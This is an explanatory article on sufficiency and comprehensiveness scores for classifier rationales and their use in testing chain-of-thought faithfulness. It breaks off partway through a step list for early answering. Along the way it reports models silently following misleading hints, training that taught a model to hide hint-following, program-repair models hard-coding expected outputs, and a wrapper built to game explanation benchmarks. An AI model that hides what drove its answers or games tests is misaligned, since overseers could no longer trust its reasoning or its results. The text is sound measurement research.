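# Applying sufficiency and comprehensiveness tests to chain-of-thought reasoning

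## Sufficiency and comprehensiveness for text highlighted in the input

Sufficiency and comprehensiveness are two scores for explanations of what a language-processing model does. Researchers devised them for text classifiers, programs that take in a text and assign a probability to each of several labels. For example, a classifier might give a film review a 0.90 probability of being positive and 0.10 of being negative. Most text classifiers are now neural networks, and nobody can work out the reason for a prediction by reading a network's millions of parameters. A common substitute is a rationale, which is a part of the input, usually some words or sentences, that a person or an algorithm marks as the reason for the prediction. Both scores test a rationale by deleting part of the input. Comprehensiveness measures how much the predicted label's probability falls when the marked words are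 removed, and sufficiency measures how much it falls when only the marked words are kept.

Large language models often produce another kind of explanation, called a chain of thought, which is reasoning written out before the final answer. A model generates text one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time, computing each token from all the text so far, including its own. When it produces the answer, its input therefore includes the chain as well as the question. Researchers now test chains with edits much like the older erasures, and *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) uses such edits to score chains for sufficiency and necessity.

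### Faithful or merely convincing

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, separate plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people, from faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the process behind the model's prediction. Asking people whether a rationale looks right measures its plausibility, but a plausible explanation can be unfaithful. For example, a text generator that learns from human-written explanations and runs beside a classifier will produce sensible-sounding output, but nothing ties that output to what the classifier did. They worry that a judge given a plausible but unfaithful explanation for a prediction that a defendant will reoffend may rely on reasoning that never took place.

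People cannot grade faithfulness directly, since anyone who understood the model well enough to do so would not need the explanation. Correct labels cannot be used to measure it either, because an explanation should be faithful whether the prediction is right or wrong. Users' decisions can also improve when explanations are unfaithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the classifier is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. The highlights would help users make better decisions, but every one would misrepresent how the classifier made its prediction.

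Highlighting words in the input amounts to claiming that they matter more than the others. Erasure tests this claim on the model itself by removing words, so it doesn't need a human judge. The test assumes that different parts of the input contribute independently of each other, an assumption Jacovi and Goldberg state but don't endorse. Language often violates it. For example, "not" does little without the word it negates. Jacovi and Goldberg also ask for faithfulness to be measured in degrees rather than as a yes or no, because any explanation simplifies the model's process and will therefore depart from it on some inputs. Scores that measure a change in probability are at least graded in this way.

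### The two formulas

The form that later work took over comes from DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*. ERASER (Evaluating Rationales And Simple English Reasoning) is a benchmark of seven datasets, among them film reviews, yes/no questions about Wikipedia passages and reports of clinical trials, with human-marked evidence for the labels. Write x for the input and r for the rationale, and let m( ) stand for the probability that the model gives to the class it predicted from the full text. Then:

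comprehensiveness = m(x) − m(x without r)

sufficiency = m(x) − m(r)

The class stays fixed throughout, even if the model would now choose another one, and the correct label plays no part.

Suppose a classifier gives the invented review "The plot drags, but the acting is superb and I would see it again" a 0.90 probability of being positive, and the rationale is "the acting is superb". Removing those words lowers the probability to 0.30, and keeping only those words gives 0.85. Comprehensiveness is 0.90 − 0.30 = 0.60, and sufficiency is 0.90 − 0.85 = 0.05. Both scores are good, because higher is better for comprehensiveness and lower is better for sufficiency. The sufficiency score confuses many readers because a low value means that the rationale is sufficient.

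Bad scores are harder to interpret. If the probability had stayed at 0.88 without the rationale, comprehensiveness would be 0.02, either because the model did not use the praise for the acting or because "I would see it again" carried the same message and was enough without it. *Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales* (Carton, Rathore and Tan, 2020) gives a real example of the second case, in which a Wikipedia comment contained two personal attacks and the annotator marked only one. The marked attack alone fully supported the prediction, but erasing it lowered the probability by just 0.001. A high sufficiency score means that the model needed something outside the rationale. For example, the score would be 0.50 if the rationale alone gave a probability of only 0.40.

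Either score can be negative. Negative comprehensiveness means that the model became more confident after the rationale was removed, which counts against the rationale. Negative sufficiency is less of a concern. *Learning from Sufficient Rationales* (Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens, 2025) shows a film review in which the words "the greatest family-oriented" get a higher positive probability alone than inside the full sentence, because the other words make the sentence less positive. In the invented review, removing the complaint about the plot might raise the probability from 0.90 to 0.96, for a sufficiency of −0.06. Kamp and colleagues conclude that sufficiency measures the effect of the words outside the rationale, and prefer to call it contextual impact. Averaged over datasets, it was positive across tasks for the classifier BERT and negative overall for ModernBERT, which is similar in size.

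Neither sufficiency nor comprehensiveness is very informative alone. *Lost in Interpretation* (2026), which compares explanations in English with explanations in the language of the input, warns of cases where the cited evidence becomes more sufficient for the label but less comprehensive. Such evidence summarizes the case for the label reasonably well, but the model could have reached the same label from other cues.

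### Averaging over several cuts, and the random ranking

Many explanation methods do not deliver a neat rationale. They give every token an importance number, and someone has to decide where the rationale stops. DeYoung and colleagues first cut at the average length of the human rationales in each dataset. To avoid depending on a single cut they also average over several, a score known as the area over the perturbation curve (AOPC). They rank the tokens by importance, erase the top 1, 5, 10, 20 and 50% in turn, and take

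AOPC = (1 / (B + 1)) × the sum, for k = 0 to B, of (m(x) − m(x without r_k))

where B is the number of cuts, here five, and r_k holds the tokens up to cut k. At k = 0 nothing has gone yet and the difference is zero. If the probability in the example fell from 0.90 to 0.88, 0.80, 0.65, 0.45 and 0.30 at the five cuts, the drops would be 0.02, 0.10, 0.25, 0.45 and 0.60. They add up to 1.42, and a sixth of that is 0.24. So an AOPC of 0.24 can belong to a model that loses 0.60 at the deepest cut, and one should not read these averages as if they were single drops. Sufficiency gets the same treatment, with the top tokens kept.

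These are the results for ERASER's film reviews, where one and the same classifier (F1, a measure of accuracy, of 0.970) stands behind all four rows:

| How the tokens are ranked | Agreement with human rationales (higher is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.417 | 0.129 | 0.097 |
| Gradient | 0.385 | 0.142 | 0.112 |
| LIME | 0.280 | 0.187 | 0.093 |
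| Random | 0.259 | 0.058 | 0.330 |

Attention here means the weight the network gives each token. The gradient measures how sensitive the output is to small changes in a token. LIME runs the classifier on many perturbed copies of the text and fits a simple model to the results.

The random row averages ten runs with random importance numbers. DeYoung and colleagues include it because the scores depend on the underlying classifier, and deleting any half of a review will usually do some damage. LIME does much better than chance, with a comprehensiveness of 0.187 against 0.058 and a sufficiency of 0.093 against 0.330. Attention does less well on some other datasets. On FEVER, a set of factual claims to check against Wikipedia, its comprehensiveness is 0.037, against 0.034 for random ranking, and both have a sufficiency of 0.122. On e-SNLI, which consists of short sentence pairs, attention has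 a sufficiency of 0.583, which is worse than the 0.487 for random ranking.

The table also shows that a more plausible explanation can be less faithful. Attention matches people's choice of words more often than the other methods do, but erasing LIME's words hurts the prediction more. LIME has something of an advantage on this test, though, because it finds its words by perturbing the text. *Normalized AOPC* (Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues, 2024) reports that critics have objected to erasure scores on these grounds, arguing that such a score is itself a way of attributing importance and may favor methods that resemble it.

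The two scores remain in use. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) uses a variant that measures how often the predicted label changes rather than how far its probability falls. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a survey, still uses ERASER's two scores to explain how faithfulness is measured, but describes such metrics as unsuitable for natural-language explanations, which include chains of thought. Three faults in the scores had been documented well before then.

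### Erased text is unlike the training data

Cutting the highlighted words out of a review leaves text that no one would write, so if the classifier's confidence drops, the cause may be the missing information or just the oddity of what remains. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, used images to measure how large the second effect can be. Their network correctly classified 76.68% of the pictures in ImageNet, a standard collection. When they replaced a random 90% of the pixels with a constant value, accuracy fell to 0.5%. But a new network trained on pictures damaged in the same way got 63.53% right. Most of the information was therefore still in the damaged pictures, and the first network could not use it because it had not been trained on such pictures.

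The proposed remedy, remove and retrain, is to erase the features ranked most important from both the training and test data, train a new network from scratch, and measure how much accuracy falls. It was tried on a toy dataset in which only four of 16 features carried information, using the worst possible ranking, with the useless features on top. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly, which made the ranking look respectable. With retraining, accuracy held until 75% of the features were gone and the informative ones began to be removed. The drawback is that the retrained network is no longer the one whose predictions needed explaining. Redundancy is also a problem, because if two features carry the same information, accuracy may hold until both are gone.

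Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, applied the objection to text but found the usual statement of it too weak. For a given trained model, removing the words is clearly what lowered the confidence. They argue instead that people expect the score to reflect what the model learned from data, but on inputs unlike any of that data, it partly reflects accidents of training.

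They illustrate this with a classifier trained on a dictionary to predict the sentiment of single words. "Erasing" a word means replacing it with the mask token that BERT-type models use for a blank. Every erased input is therefore the same lone mask, which did not appear in the training data. The probability the classifier gives for it depends largely on the random starting weights and the settings, and this arbitrary number affects the score of every word in the dictionary.

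Hase and colleagues therefore train the classifier on erased text from the start. Each training batch contains every example twice, once whole and once with only a random 5, 10, 20 or 50% of its tokens left. The same classifier is then both used and tested, which removes the main weakness of retraining afterwards. Across six datasets, accuracy fell by 0.7 points on average, while accuracy on erased inputs rose by up to 22.9 points. The explanation scores got worse. On BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions, the best rationales found by random search had a comprehensiveness of 55.78 (out of 100) with the ordinary classifier and 31.62 with the specially trained one. Hase and colleagues infer that high scores are easier to get on inputs unlike the training data, because the model's confidence is easier to push to an extreme.

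The ranking of methods changed less than their scores. Among the eight ways of finding rationales compared on BoolQ, the best stayed first and the bottom four kept their order. The only real change was that random search fell from second place to fourth. How tokens are erased also matters, though studies differ on how much. Hase and colleagues found that accuracy differed by up to 10.45 points between replacing tokens with the mask and replacing them with zeros. Kamp and colleagues got similar sufficiency scores from deletion and masking.

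### Scores depend on the model's baseline

Some classifiers favour one answer before they see any text. Carton and colleagues trained one to detect personal attacks in Wikipedia comments, and it was so biased towards "no attack" that it predicted this for an empty input. They define sufficiency as 1 minus the drop, so higher is better. Because of the bias, an empty rationale for the harmless comment "makes sense . have a good one ." counted as almost perfectly sufficient, at 0.971, and not at all comprehensive, at 0.0, so neither score measures the quality of the rationale.

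They correct for this with the "null difference", the drop from the full text to no text at all. Normalised comprehensiveness is the ordinary score divided by the null difference. Normalised sufficiency is the share of the null difference that the rationale recovers. They set negative drops to zero and keep both results between 0 and 1. Suppose the classifier in the invented example gives an empty text a 0.20 probability of being positive. The null difference is 0.90 − 0.20 = 0.70, so comprehensiveness becomes 0.60 / 0.70 = 0.86, and sufficiency becomes (0.85 − 0.20) / 0.70 = 0.93. A second classifier might also give 0.90 to the full text and 0.85 to the rationale, but 0.80 to an empty text. Its raw sufficiency is the same 0.05, but its normalised sufficiency is only (0.85 − 0.80) / 0.10 = 0.50, because its prediction hardly depends on the text.

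The correction changed several findings. Rationales for "no attack" were barely more informative than no text, and on FEVER comprehensiveness became even across the two classes, so the earlier gap had come from the model's bias. The raw scores also raise a concern for comparing models. In five of six datasets, human rationales looked less sufficient with RoBERTa, the most accurate model in the study, than with far simpler models.

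Another problem besides bias is that even perfect explanations get different scores from different models, as Edin and colleagues show. Suppose two models each compute a weighted sum of four inputs, all equal to 1. The first model's weights are 0.2, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.4, and the second's are 0.0, 0.1, 0.7 and 0.2. Each input's true importance is its weight. If the inputs are erased one by one, most important first, the output's average drop from its original value is 0.75 for the first model and 0.90 for the second. The second model scores higher only because it concentrates its weight on fewer inputs. In real classifiers, the best attainable score on short reviews averaged around 0.3 for one model and 0.8 for another, so a score of 0.25 is close to perfect for the first and poor for the second. Eleven studies at leading venues had compared models on such scores.

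Their own normalisation places a score between the worst and the best that any order of erasure could achieve for that model and text:

normalised AOPC = (AOPC − lowest possible) / (highest possible − lowest possible)

An exact answer requires trying every order, which is feasible only for very short texts, so for longer ones they use a search that keeps the few most promising orders at each step. Normalisation mainly affects comparisons between models. On the news dataset AG-News, the comprehensiveness rankings of models before and after normalisation had a correlation of only 0.25, where 1 means no change. For rankings of explanation methods within a model, the correlation was 0.90. Anyone who only wants to know which of two methods explains a given classifier better can mostly skip normalisation.

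*Incorporating Attribution Importance for Improving Faithfulness Metrics* (Zhao and Aletras, 2023) introduces soft versions of both tests. Ordinary erasure treats all tokens above an importance cutoff alike and ignores the rest. The soft versions randomly set to zero some of the numbers in the vector that represents each token, rather than removing selected tokens whole. For a token with importance *a*, soft comprehensiveness zeroes each number with probability *a*, while soft sufficiency keeps each number with probability *a*. This distorts the input less and takes every token's importance into account.

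To see whether this helps, they checked how often a real explanation scored better than a random one for the same text. It did so in 52.9% of pairs with soft comprehensiveness, against 39.4% with the ordinary normalised version, and in 46.2% with soft sufficiency, against 34.9%. Even with the best of the four scores, the real explanation came out ahead in little more than half of the pairs. The choice of version can also decide a study's result. Zhao and Aletras (2024), in *Comparing Explanation Faithfulness between Multilingual and Monolingual Fine-tuned Language Models*, divide each score by its random baseline, so 1 means no better than chance. In French, ordinary comprehensiveness was 1.510 for a single-language model and 1.055 for its multilingual counterpart, but soft comprehensiveness was nearly the same for both, at 1.095 and 1.099.

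### Higher scores without better explanations

Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, turn the strangeness of erased text into a way of cheating. (Goodhart's law is the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once people aim at it.) They leave the classifier's predictions on normal text alone, leave the explanations alone, and still push the scores close to their limits. The method works like this:

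1. Take a classifier and a method for finding rationales, and let the rationale be the top 10% of tokens. Make three versions of every training text: the whole text, the rationale alone, and the remainder without the rationale.
2. Train a second network, the case detector, to recognise which version it has in front of it and, for the two partial versions, which label the classifier had predicted. With two labels that makes five cases.
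3. Put the detector in front of the classifier. If the text is whole, pass it on and return the classifier's usual output.
4. If the text is a rationale for some label, return probability 1 for that label. If it is a remainder, return 0 for that label and 1 for another.

With a flawless detector, the full example review would still get 0.90. The rationale alone would get 1 and the remainder 0, so comprehensiveness would be 0.90 and sufficiency −0.10, the best possible values when the full review gets 0.90.

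Real detectors came close. On the film reviews, with attention as the explanation method, the detector was right 93.3% of the time and comprehensiveness rose from 0.18 to 0.89. The F1 score stayed at 92.4 because predictions on whole texts had not changed. Average confidence fell from 77.7% to 1.6% on the remainders and rose from 85.8% to 100% on the rationales. On BoolQ, LIME's comprehensiveness rose from 0.09 to 0.73. Hsia and colleagues reverse the sign of sufficiency, which lets them add it to comprehensiveness, and the sum cannot exceed 1. For LIME on BoolQ, the sum rose from 0.16 to 1.00.

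The wrapper shows that a model's behaviour on erased text can differ from its behaviour on normal text, so scores based on the first may be poor evidence about the second. Nobody would build such a wrapper in good faith, and a reader with access to the code would spot it, but a model trained to do well on these scores could develop a milder form of the same mismatch without anyone intending it.

A separate evaluator model can also give high scores to rationales that don't reflect how the classifier made its prediction. EVAL-X, an earlier proposal, trains an evaluator on randomly masked texts and checks whether it can recover the label from the rationale alone. Hsia and colleagues took the classifier's prediction and used as the rationale the words in the text that were most typical of that label in the training data. With ten words, the evaluator was right 83.7% of the time, against 92.5%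 for the classifier on full texts, which was close enough to pass their threshold for an honest explanation. Their method used no information about how the classifier had arrived at the label.

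## Mapping the two scores onto a question, a chain and an answer

Both scores carry over to chains of thought with one substitution. Write Q for the question, C for the chain and A for the answer the model gives after writing the chain. The model answers from Q followed by C, so if C takes the place of the rationale, removing it leaves Q, and keeping nothing else leaves C:

comprehensiveness = p(A | Q, C) − p(A | Q)

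sufficiency = p(A | Q, C) − p(A | C)

The vertical bar means "given", so p(A | Q) is the probability the model assigns to A when its input contains the question and no chain. A stays fixed throughout, as the predicted class did.

Suppose a multiple-choice question reads "Pens come in packs of 6. Maya buys 4 packs and gives away 9 pens. How many are left?" The model writes "Four packs of 6 make 24 pens, and 24 − 9 = 15" and picks 15 from four options. It gives 15 a probability of 0.96 when it has the question and the chain, 0.40 when it must answer without the chain, and 0.93 when it has the chain and the options but no question. Comprehensiveness is 0.96 − 0.40 = 0.56 and sufficiency is 0.96 − 0.93 = 0.03, both good by the old standards. A stronger model might write exactly the same chain and also give 15 a probability of 0.96 with it, but 0.94 from the question alone. Its comprehensiveness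 would be only 0.02.

The term p(A | Q) can mean two things. In the example the model had to answer at once. The other reading lets the model write whatever chains it likes and averages over them:

p(A | Q) = the sum, over all chains c, of p(c | Q) × p(A | Q, c)

Yu, Wang and colleagues (2025) write the probability of an answer in this second way in *Causal Sufficiency and Necessity Improves Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, but erasure tests need the first reading. The two readings can give very different scores. A model that cannot do the sum in one go, but nearly always writes a correct chain, might have an averaged p(A | Q) of 0.95. Comprehensiveness would then be 0.01 instead of 0.56, because it would compare one chain with the model's typical chain.

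Most tests of chains change only part of C. Early answering cuts the chain after some step and makes the model answer from what is left. Step deletion removes one step and keeps the others. In *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity*, Basu and Chakraborty (2026) remove one sentence at a time and record only whether the answer changes. This loses detail but works on commercial models that don't provide probabilities. The paraphrase test rewords steps and keeps their meaning.

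| Test | Old score it most resembles | Where the likeness ends |
|---|---|---|
| Early answering | Comprehensiveness averaged over several cuts (AOPC) | The cuts follow the order of writing, not a ranking by importance |
| Step deletion | Comprehensiveness, with one step as the rationale | Later steps may repeat the result of the missing one |
| Paraphrase test | Comprehensiveness, with the exact wording as the rationale | An unchanged answer is the good result |

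All three tests resemble comprehensiveness because they keep the question in place. When early answering removes every step, it gives exactly p(A | Q, C) − p(A | Q). Measuring sufficiency in the original sense requires removing the question, which few testers do.

### Erasing a chain destroys no evidence

A rationale is a subset of the input. If someone deletes "the acting is superb" from a film review, the model can't recover it from the remaining words. But a chain is something the model produced from the question, so deleting it removes only the written working and leaves every fact about Maya's pens in place.

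Information theory makes the difference exact. Let Y be the correct answer, and let H(Y | Q) be the uncertainty about Y that remains for someone who knows Q and has unlimited time to think. The information that the chain adds is

I(Y; C | Q) = H(Y | Q) − H(Y | Q, C)

If Q fixes the correct answer, as it does here, then H(Y | Q) = 0. Uncertainty cannot be negative, and further text cannot increase it on average, so H(Y | Q, C) is also 0 and the difference is zero, however good or bad the chain is. For the review, the corresponding quantity is the information that the erased words add to the remaining ones, which is positive whenever the erased words gave the reader information that the others did not.

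The result also holds for questions whose text does not determine the answer. A model produces its chain from the question, its fixed weights and random draws that are independent of the correct answer, so the chain cannot add information about Y that Q lacks. The exception is when the model copies search results or program output into the chain. That text comes from outside the model, so deleting it removes evidence.

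Comprehensiveness can still be high for a chain, because the score concerns the model's own answer and the model does not have unlimited time to think. Liu, Zhang and Lei (2026), in *Reasoning in Two Dimensions*, measure I(A; C | Q), the information that the steps add about the answer the model itself will give. This can be well above zero, since one sampled chain may end in 15 and another in 13. They split it into two parts:

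I(A; C | Q) = I(A; S | Q) + I(A; the other steps | Q, S)

Here S is a smallest set of steps from which, together with the question, the answer follows logically. Liu and colleagues count the second part as unfaithful. If the model's final answer to the pen question also depended on an abandoned first attempt earlier in the chain, that dependence would belong to the second part, because a reader following the argument would not expect it. In their experiments on mathematics and on questions that need several facts, the model's predictions tended to be more uncertain when the answer showed more of this unfaithfulness, but the link with wrong answers was weak or inconsistent.

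For chains, comprehensiveness measures whether the model can reach the same answer without writing out the working. Even I(A; C | Q) doesn't measure this. If the model always writes its most likely next token, the question determines both the chain and the answer, so the chain adds zero information in this sense as well. Yet the same model may get the pens wrong if it has to answer at once, because it then has to do all the computation before its first word instead of spreading it over many tokens.

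This changes the meaning of a low score. The text left after removing a rationale sometimes carried the same information, but the question left after removing a chain always does, so a low score cannot show that the model ignored what it wrote. *CASE* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) tested Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions. Replacing each chain with dots changed only 4.2% of the answers, while replacing it with a chain that another model had written to support a different answer changed 96.2%. Llama did not need its chain for most of these questions, but it almost always followed the replacement. The second result has a weakness, because the replacement chain introduces an argument that Llama might never have produced.

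### The chain alone is usually enough

Sufficiency has the opposite fault. Almost any chain does well on it, because chains usually restate the question and then state the answer. The one about the pens contains every number needed, and if it ended with "The answer is 15", the model could just copy the answer. The sufficiency score would be close to zero even if the model had computed 15 before writing the chain and the rest of the chain had no effect on the answer. Cutting off the last sentence helps only a little, because the model can still work out the answer from "24 − 9". This is less of a problem with an extract from a film review, which can contain only the reviewer's words.

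Some of the models in ERASER pass this test by design. One network extracts a passage and a second receives only that passage, so DeYoung and colleagues treat the extracts as faithful by construction and give them no erasure scores. *Markovian Transformers for Informative Language Modeling* (2024) applies the same design to chains. The model writes a chain from the question and then must predict the answer from the chain alone. This guarantees that the answer depends on the chain, but not that the chain shows how the model found the answer, because the model could work out the answer silently in the first stage and write it into the chain. Wang and colleagues expect something like this if training forces the chain alone to determine the answer from the start, and they warn of low-quality chains that simply reveal the answer.

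A chain can also fail the test because the tester has removed information needed to turn its conclusion into an answer. Without the answer options, nobody can tell that 15 is option B, so Wang and colleagues leave the options in. True-or-false questions are harder to handle. A chain that ends "so this could not have happened" supports True or False depending on what the question claimed. On StrategyQA, a set of such questions that each require several facts, Wang and colleagues hid varying shares of the question from a version of Llama that they had trained to rely on its chain. Accuracy was 76.6% with 80% of the question's tokens hidden and 71.4% with all of them hidden. This drop may come from hiding the claim that the model has to judge, in which case it would reflect a problem with the test rather than the chain.

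### Sufficiency, completeness and necessity

Jia, Benton and Easley bring these comparisons into one scheme in *Faithfulness as Information Flow*. In their view a chain is faithful when information that matters for the answer travels from the question into the chain and from the chain into the answer. An unfaithful model has a shortcut from question to answer. Their standard case is a question with a misleading hint attached. The model changes its answer to match the hint, while the chain stays nearly the same as before and never mentions it. They require three properties:

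- Sufficiency: the chain leaves little uncertainty about the answer, so H(A | C) is low.
- Completeness: once the chain is known, the question adds almost nothing about the answer, so I(Q; A | C) is close to zero. The silent hint violates this.
- Necessity: changing the chain changes the answer.

Sufficiency, necessity and completeness do not imply one another. A chain written after the model has chosen its answer can be sufficient without being necessary. A necessary chain can still leave out a hint that affected the answer. If a model gives the same answer to every question, its chains are trivially complete because there is nothing about the answer left to explain.

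To measure sufficiency, Jia and colleagues give the chain to a separate reference model and compute the entropy of its prediction, which measures how uncertain that model is about the answer. Using a second model avoids relying on the tested model to evaluate its own chain. However, entropy does not depend on which answer the reference model favours. If a chain strongly supported 13 and the tested model then answered 15, the entropy would be low and the chain would look sufficient. ERASER's formula would detect the mismatch, because p(15 | C) would be small.

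For completeness and necessity they use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far apart two probability distributions are. It is zero when they agree:

KL completeness measure = KL( p(A | Q, C) ‖ p(A | C) ), lower is better

KL necessity measure = KL( p(A | Q, C) ‖ p(A | Q) ), higher is better

The KL divergence is the sum, over all possible answers, of the first probability multiplied by the natural logarithm of the first probability divided by the second. In the pen example, it is 0.008 for completeness and 0.73 for necessity if the three wrong options share the leftover probability equally. It covers every option, not just the chosen one, but it is never negative, so it cannot show that removing something made the model more confident in its answer.

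The divergence is also unreliable when a model is nearly certain. Suppose the model gives its answer a probability of 0.9999 from the full text. One edit lowers this to 0.01 and another to 0.0001. The plain drops are nearly equal, at 0.99 and 1.00, but the divergences are 4.6 and 9.2. Jia and colleagues had a similar problem with a program-repair model whose answers had become almost certain. Its KL completeness measure rose and fell with the entropy of the answer, which had little to do with shortcuts.

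Jia and colleagues' third family of measures uses gradients. For each token, they compute how strongly a tiny change in the numbers that represent it would affect the model's loss on the answer. The completeness measure is the share of this sensitivity that falls on the question's tokens, where lower is better, and the necessity measure is the share that falls on the chain's tokens, where higher is better. This method removes no text, so it avoids giving the model odd inputs with parts erased. But the effect of a tiny change to a token may differ from the effect of deleting it, and Jia and colleagues describe all their measures as diagnostics, not definitive causal tests.

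They checked the measures on GPQA, a set of very hard multiple-choice science questions, with hints added. They kept only the cases in which the hint had changed the model's answer, and four large language models judged whether each chain acknowledged the hint's influence. The judges found that 89.4% of Qwen3-8B's chains did, compared with 54.3% of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-14B's. A good measure should therefore rank Qwen as more faithful, as the entropy measure and both gradient measures did. The KL necessity measure separated the two models clearly but ranked DeepSeek higher, as if removing the chain mattered less for Qwen.

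Jia and colleagues conclude that the KL necessity measure has some bias. A likely source is that erasing a chain leaves all the evidence in place. Every answer in this sample had changed because of a hint, which is part of the question. A model that writes "the hint suggests B, so I will choose B" can choose B just as easily without writing anything. Its chain is honest but unnecessary, and a necessity measure detects only that it is unnecessary.

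The check compares only two models, so a measure that ranked them at random would be right half the time. The two gradient measures are also not independent, because both are shares of one total, and adding up sensitivity over tokens may favour longer chains. Their training experiments, however, provide further support. They trained a small model, Gemma 3 with one billion parameters, on arithmetic questions whose hints were right 75% of the time. Ordinary reinforcement learning taught it to follow wrong hints while seldom mentioning them. Four altered versions of the training, all meant to weaken the shortcut from question to answer, made its chains mention the hint much more often, and the entropy and gradient measures also improved.

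In the same experiment, they changed the hint's value, once in the question and once in the chain, and compared how far each change moved the answer. The copy in the question had more influence after ordinary training, but the copy in the chain had about as much or more after three of the four altered versions of training. The measures tracked honesty less closely in the program-repair task, where models often cheated by hard-coding the expected outputs. The version of training whose chains disclosed the cheating most consistently did not have the highest gradient necessity.

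### One name, several measurements

These papers use the names differently, so readers have to check each definition. Jia and colleagues' completeness compares the same two conditions as ERASER's sufficiency, namely the question and chain against the chain alone. Their necessity compares the same conditions as ERASER's comprehensiveness. Their sufficiency measures only the uncertainty that the chain leaves, without comparing two conditions.

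Other papers use the two terms differently. Basu and Chakraborty define sufficiency as how often a single step, without the rest of the chain, recovers the original answer. They count a low value as faithful because, in real step-by-step reasoning, no single step should be enough to produce the answer. Their formal definition also includes the question, so a high value may only mean that the model could answer without any steps. Yu and colleagues call a chain sufficient if it leads to the correct answer with the question present, so their sufficiency measures accuracy. They test necessity by replacing a step and having a model regenerate the later steps. *Agentic LLM reasoning in pediatric diabetes outcome prediction from multimodal medical records* (2026) keeps ERASER's names but reports sufficiency as 1 minus the absolute change in probability, so higher is better. Because the change is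 absolute, a rationale that raises the probability by 0.06 is penalized as much as one that lowers it by 0.06.

| Work | Name | What it measures | Good value |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeYoung and colleagues | Comprehensiveness | Full input against input without the rationale | High |
| Jia and colleagues | Necessity | Question and chain against question alone | High |
| Yu and colleagues | Necessity | How often a replaced step, with later steps rewritten, spoils a correct answer | High |
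| DeYoung and colleagues | Sufficiency | Full input against rationale alone | Low |
| Jia and colleagues | Completeness | Question and chain against chain alone | Low |
| Jia and colleagues | Sufficiency | Uncertainty about the answer given the chain alone | Low |
| Basu and Chakraborty | Sufficiency | How often one step without the others gives the answer | Low |
| Yu and colleagues | Sufficiency | Whether the full chain gives the correct answer | High |

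### Hiding the question is not the same as deleting it

Even two measures that compare "question and chain" with "chain alone" may differ in how they remove the question. The old tests deleted text, whereas Jia and colleagues and Wang and colleagues block attention. A language model computes a set of internal states (long lists of numbers) at every token position, and attention lets each position use the states at earlier ones. A mask sets some of these connections to zero. When the connections from answer to question are blocked, the model can no longer use the question directly while it answers.

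The model can still use the states at the chain's positions, which it computed while the question was visible. Suppose the pen question comes with the remark that a professor thinks the answer is 13, and the chain ends with "That settles it." Someone who reads only the chain can't tell what was settled, but the states at those three words may well encode 13. If a tester deletes the question and feeds the chain back in as plain text, the model has to compute new states without the remark, so that information is lost.

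Wang and colleagues define a faithful chain by p(A | Q, C) = p(A | C), where C is the visible text. They prove a weaker statement about the mask, p(A | Q, h) = p(A | h), where h stands for the states at the chain's positions, and they note that h may still contain information about the question. In *Structured Thoughts For Improved Reasoning And Context Pruning*, Sarwar, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) use the same ability of states to retain information from text that is later masked. They train models to alternate between scratch work and short conclusions, and they block later tokens from attending to the scratch work once the conclusion is written. They point out that the information is not completely lost, because the model computed the conclusion's states while it could still attend to the scratch work.

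Mehrafarin, Parekh and Konstas (2026), in *When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States*, examined how much information the hidden states at chain positions contain. They had Llama 3.1 8B solve school arithmetic problems with a chain and saved its states. Then they gave it the same problems with an instruction to answer directly, and it got only 8.7% right. In these direct-answer runs, they overwrote one state at a time with one saved from the chain. For 99.5% of the problems, at least one such transplant led to the correct answer, including some where the original chain had ended in a wrong answer.

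The 99.5% figure takes the best result from many attempts per problem, covering every token of the chain at about half of the model's layers. Single transplants in the middle layers worked only about 31% of the time. The model could also see the question throughout the second run, so the experiment doesn't show that the states hold the solution by themselves. Transplants from the first quarter of the chain worked best, and the model succeeded most often when it went on to write out a full solution. The transplants may therefore have worked partly by leading the model to reason step by step, which the direct instruction had suppressed. But when Mehrafarin and colleagues replaced the successful transplants with random numbers of the same overall size, only 20.7% still worked, so the states do contribute something useful beyond disturbing the model.

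Masking the question instead of deleting it can change a score a great deal. Wang and colleagues compared the two methods on one trained version of Llama-3.1-8B. On ARC-Easy, its accuracy was similar with masking (94.4%) and deletion (93.8%), but its early-answering score, which is higher when cutting the chain changes the answer more often, was 0.281 with masking and 0.066 with deletion. They take this as a point in favour of masking. But masking also raised the untrained model's score from 0.029 to 0.266 without improving its chains, since the mask acts only while the model answers. The higher score describes a model that has no access to the question while answering, and most people use models without that restriction.

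Blocking the chain does not raise this problem, because attention runs only from later tokens to earlier ones, so the states at the question's positions contain nothing from the chain. Masking the chain is therefore nearly the same as deleting it, and the KL necessity measure roughly captures how much the answer distribution changes without the chain. The KL completeness measure needs more care, since a hint that the chain never mentions could still reach the answer through the chain's states and produce a good score. The entropy measure is a partial safeguard, because the reference model reads only the chain's text. If the masked model's answer has low entropy and the reference model's does not, the states may contain information missing from the text, although the reference model may also just be too weak to follow the argument.

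## Early answering, or cutting the chain short

Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, introduced early answering as a test for post-hoc reasoning, which is reasoning written after the answer was already settled. If a model gives the same answer from the first half of its chain as from the whole, the second half did not change the answer. They tested an assistant model with 175 billion parameters, built by the AI company Anthropic, on eight sets of multiple-choice questions. The procedure was:

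1. Ask the model to think step by step, and sample 100 chains for each question, with enough randomness that they differ.
2. After each complete chain, ask for the single most likely answer and read off the probability of each option. The top option is the original answer.
3. Split the chain into sentences.
4. Cut it at every possible point, keeping no sentences, then the first, then the first two, and so on.
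5. Put each shortened chain in place of the full one and ask for the answer in the same words.
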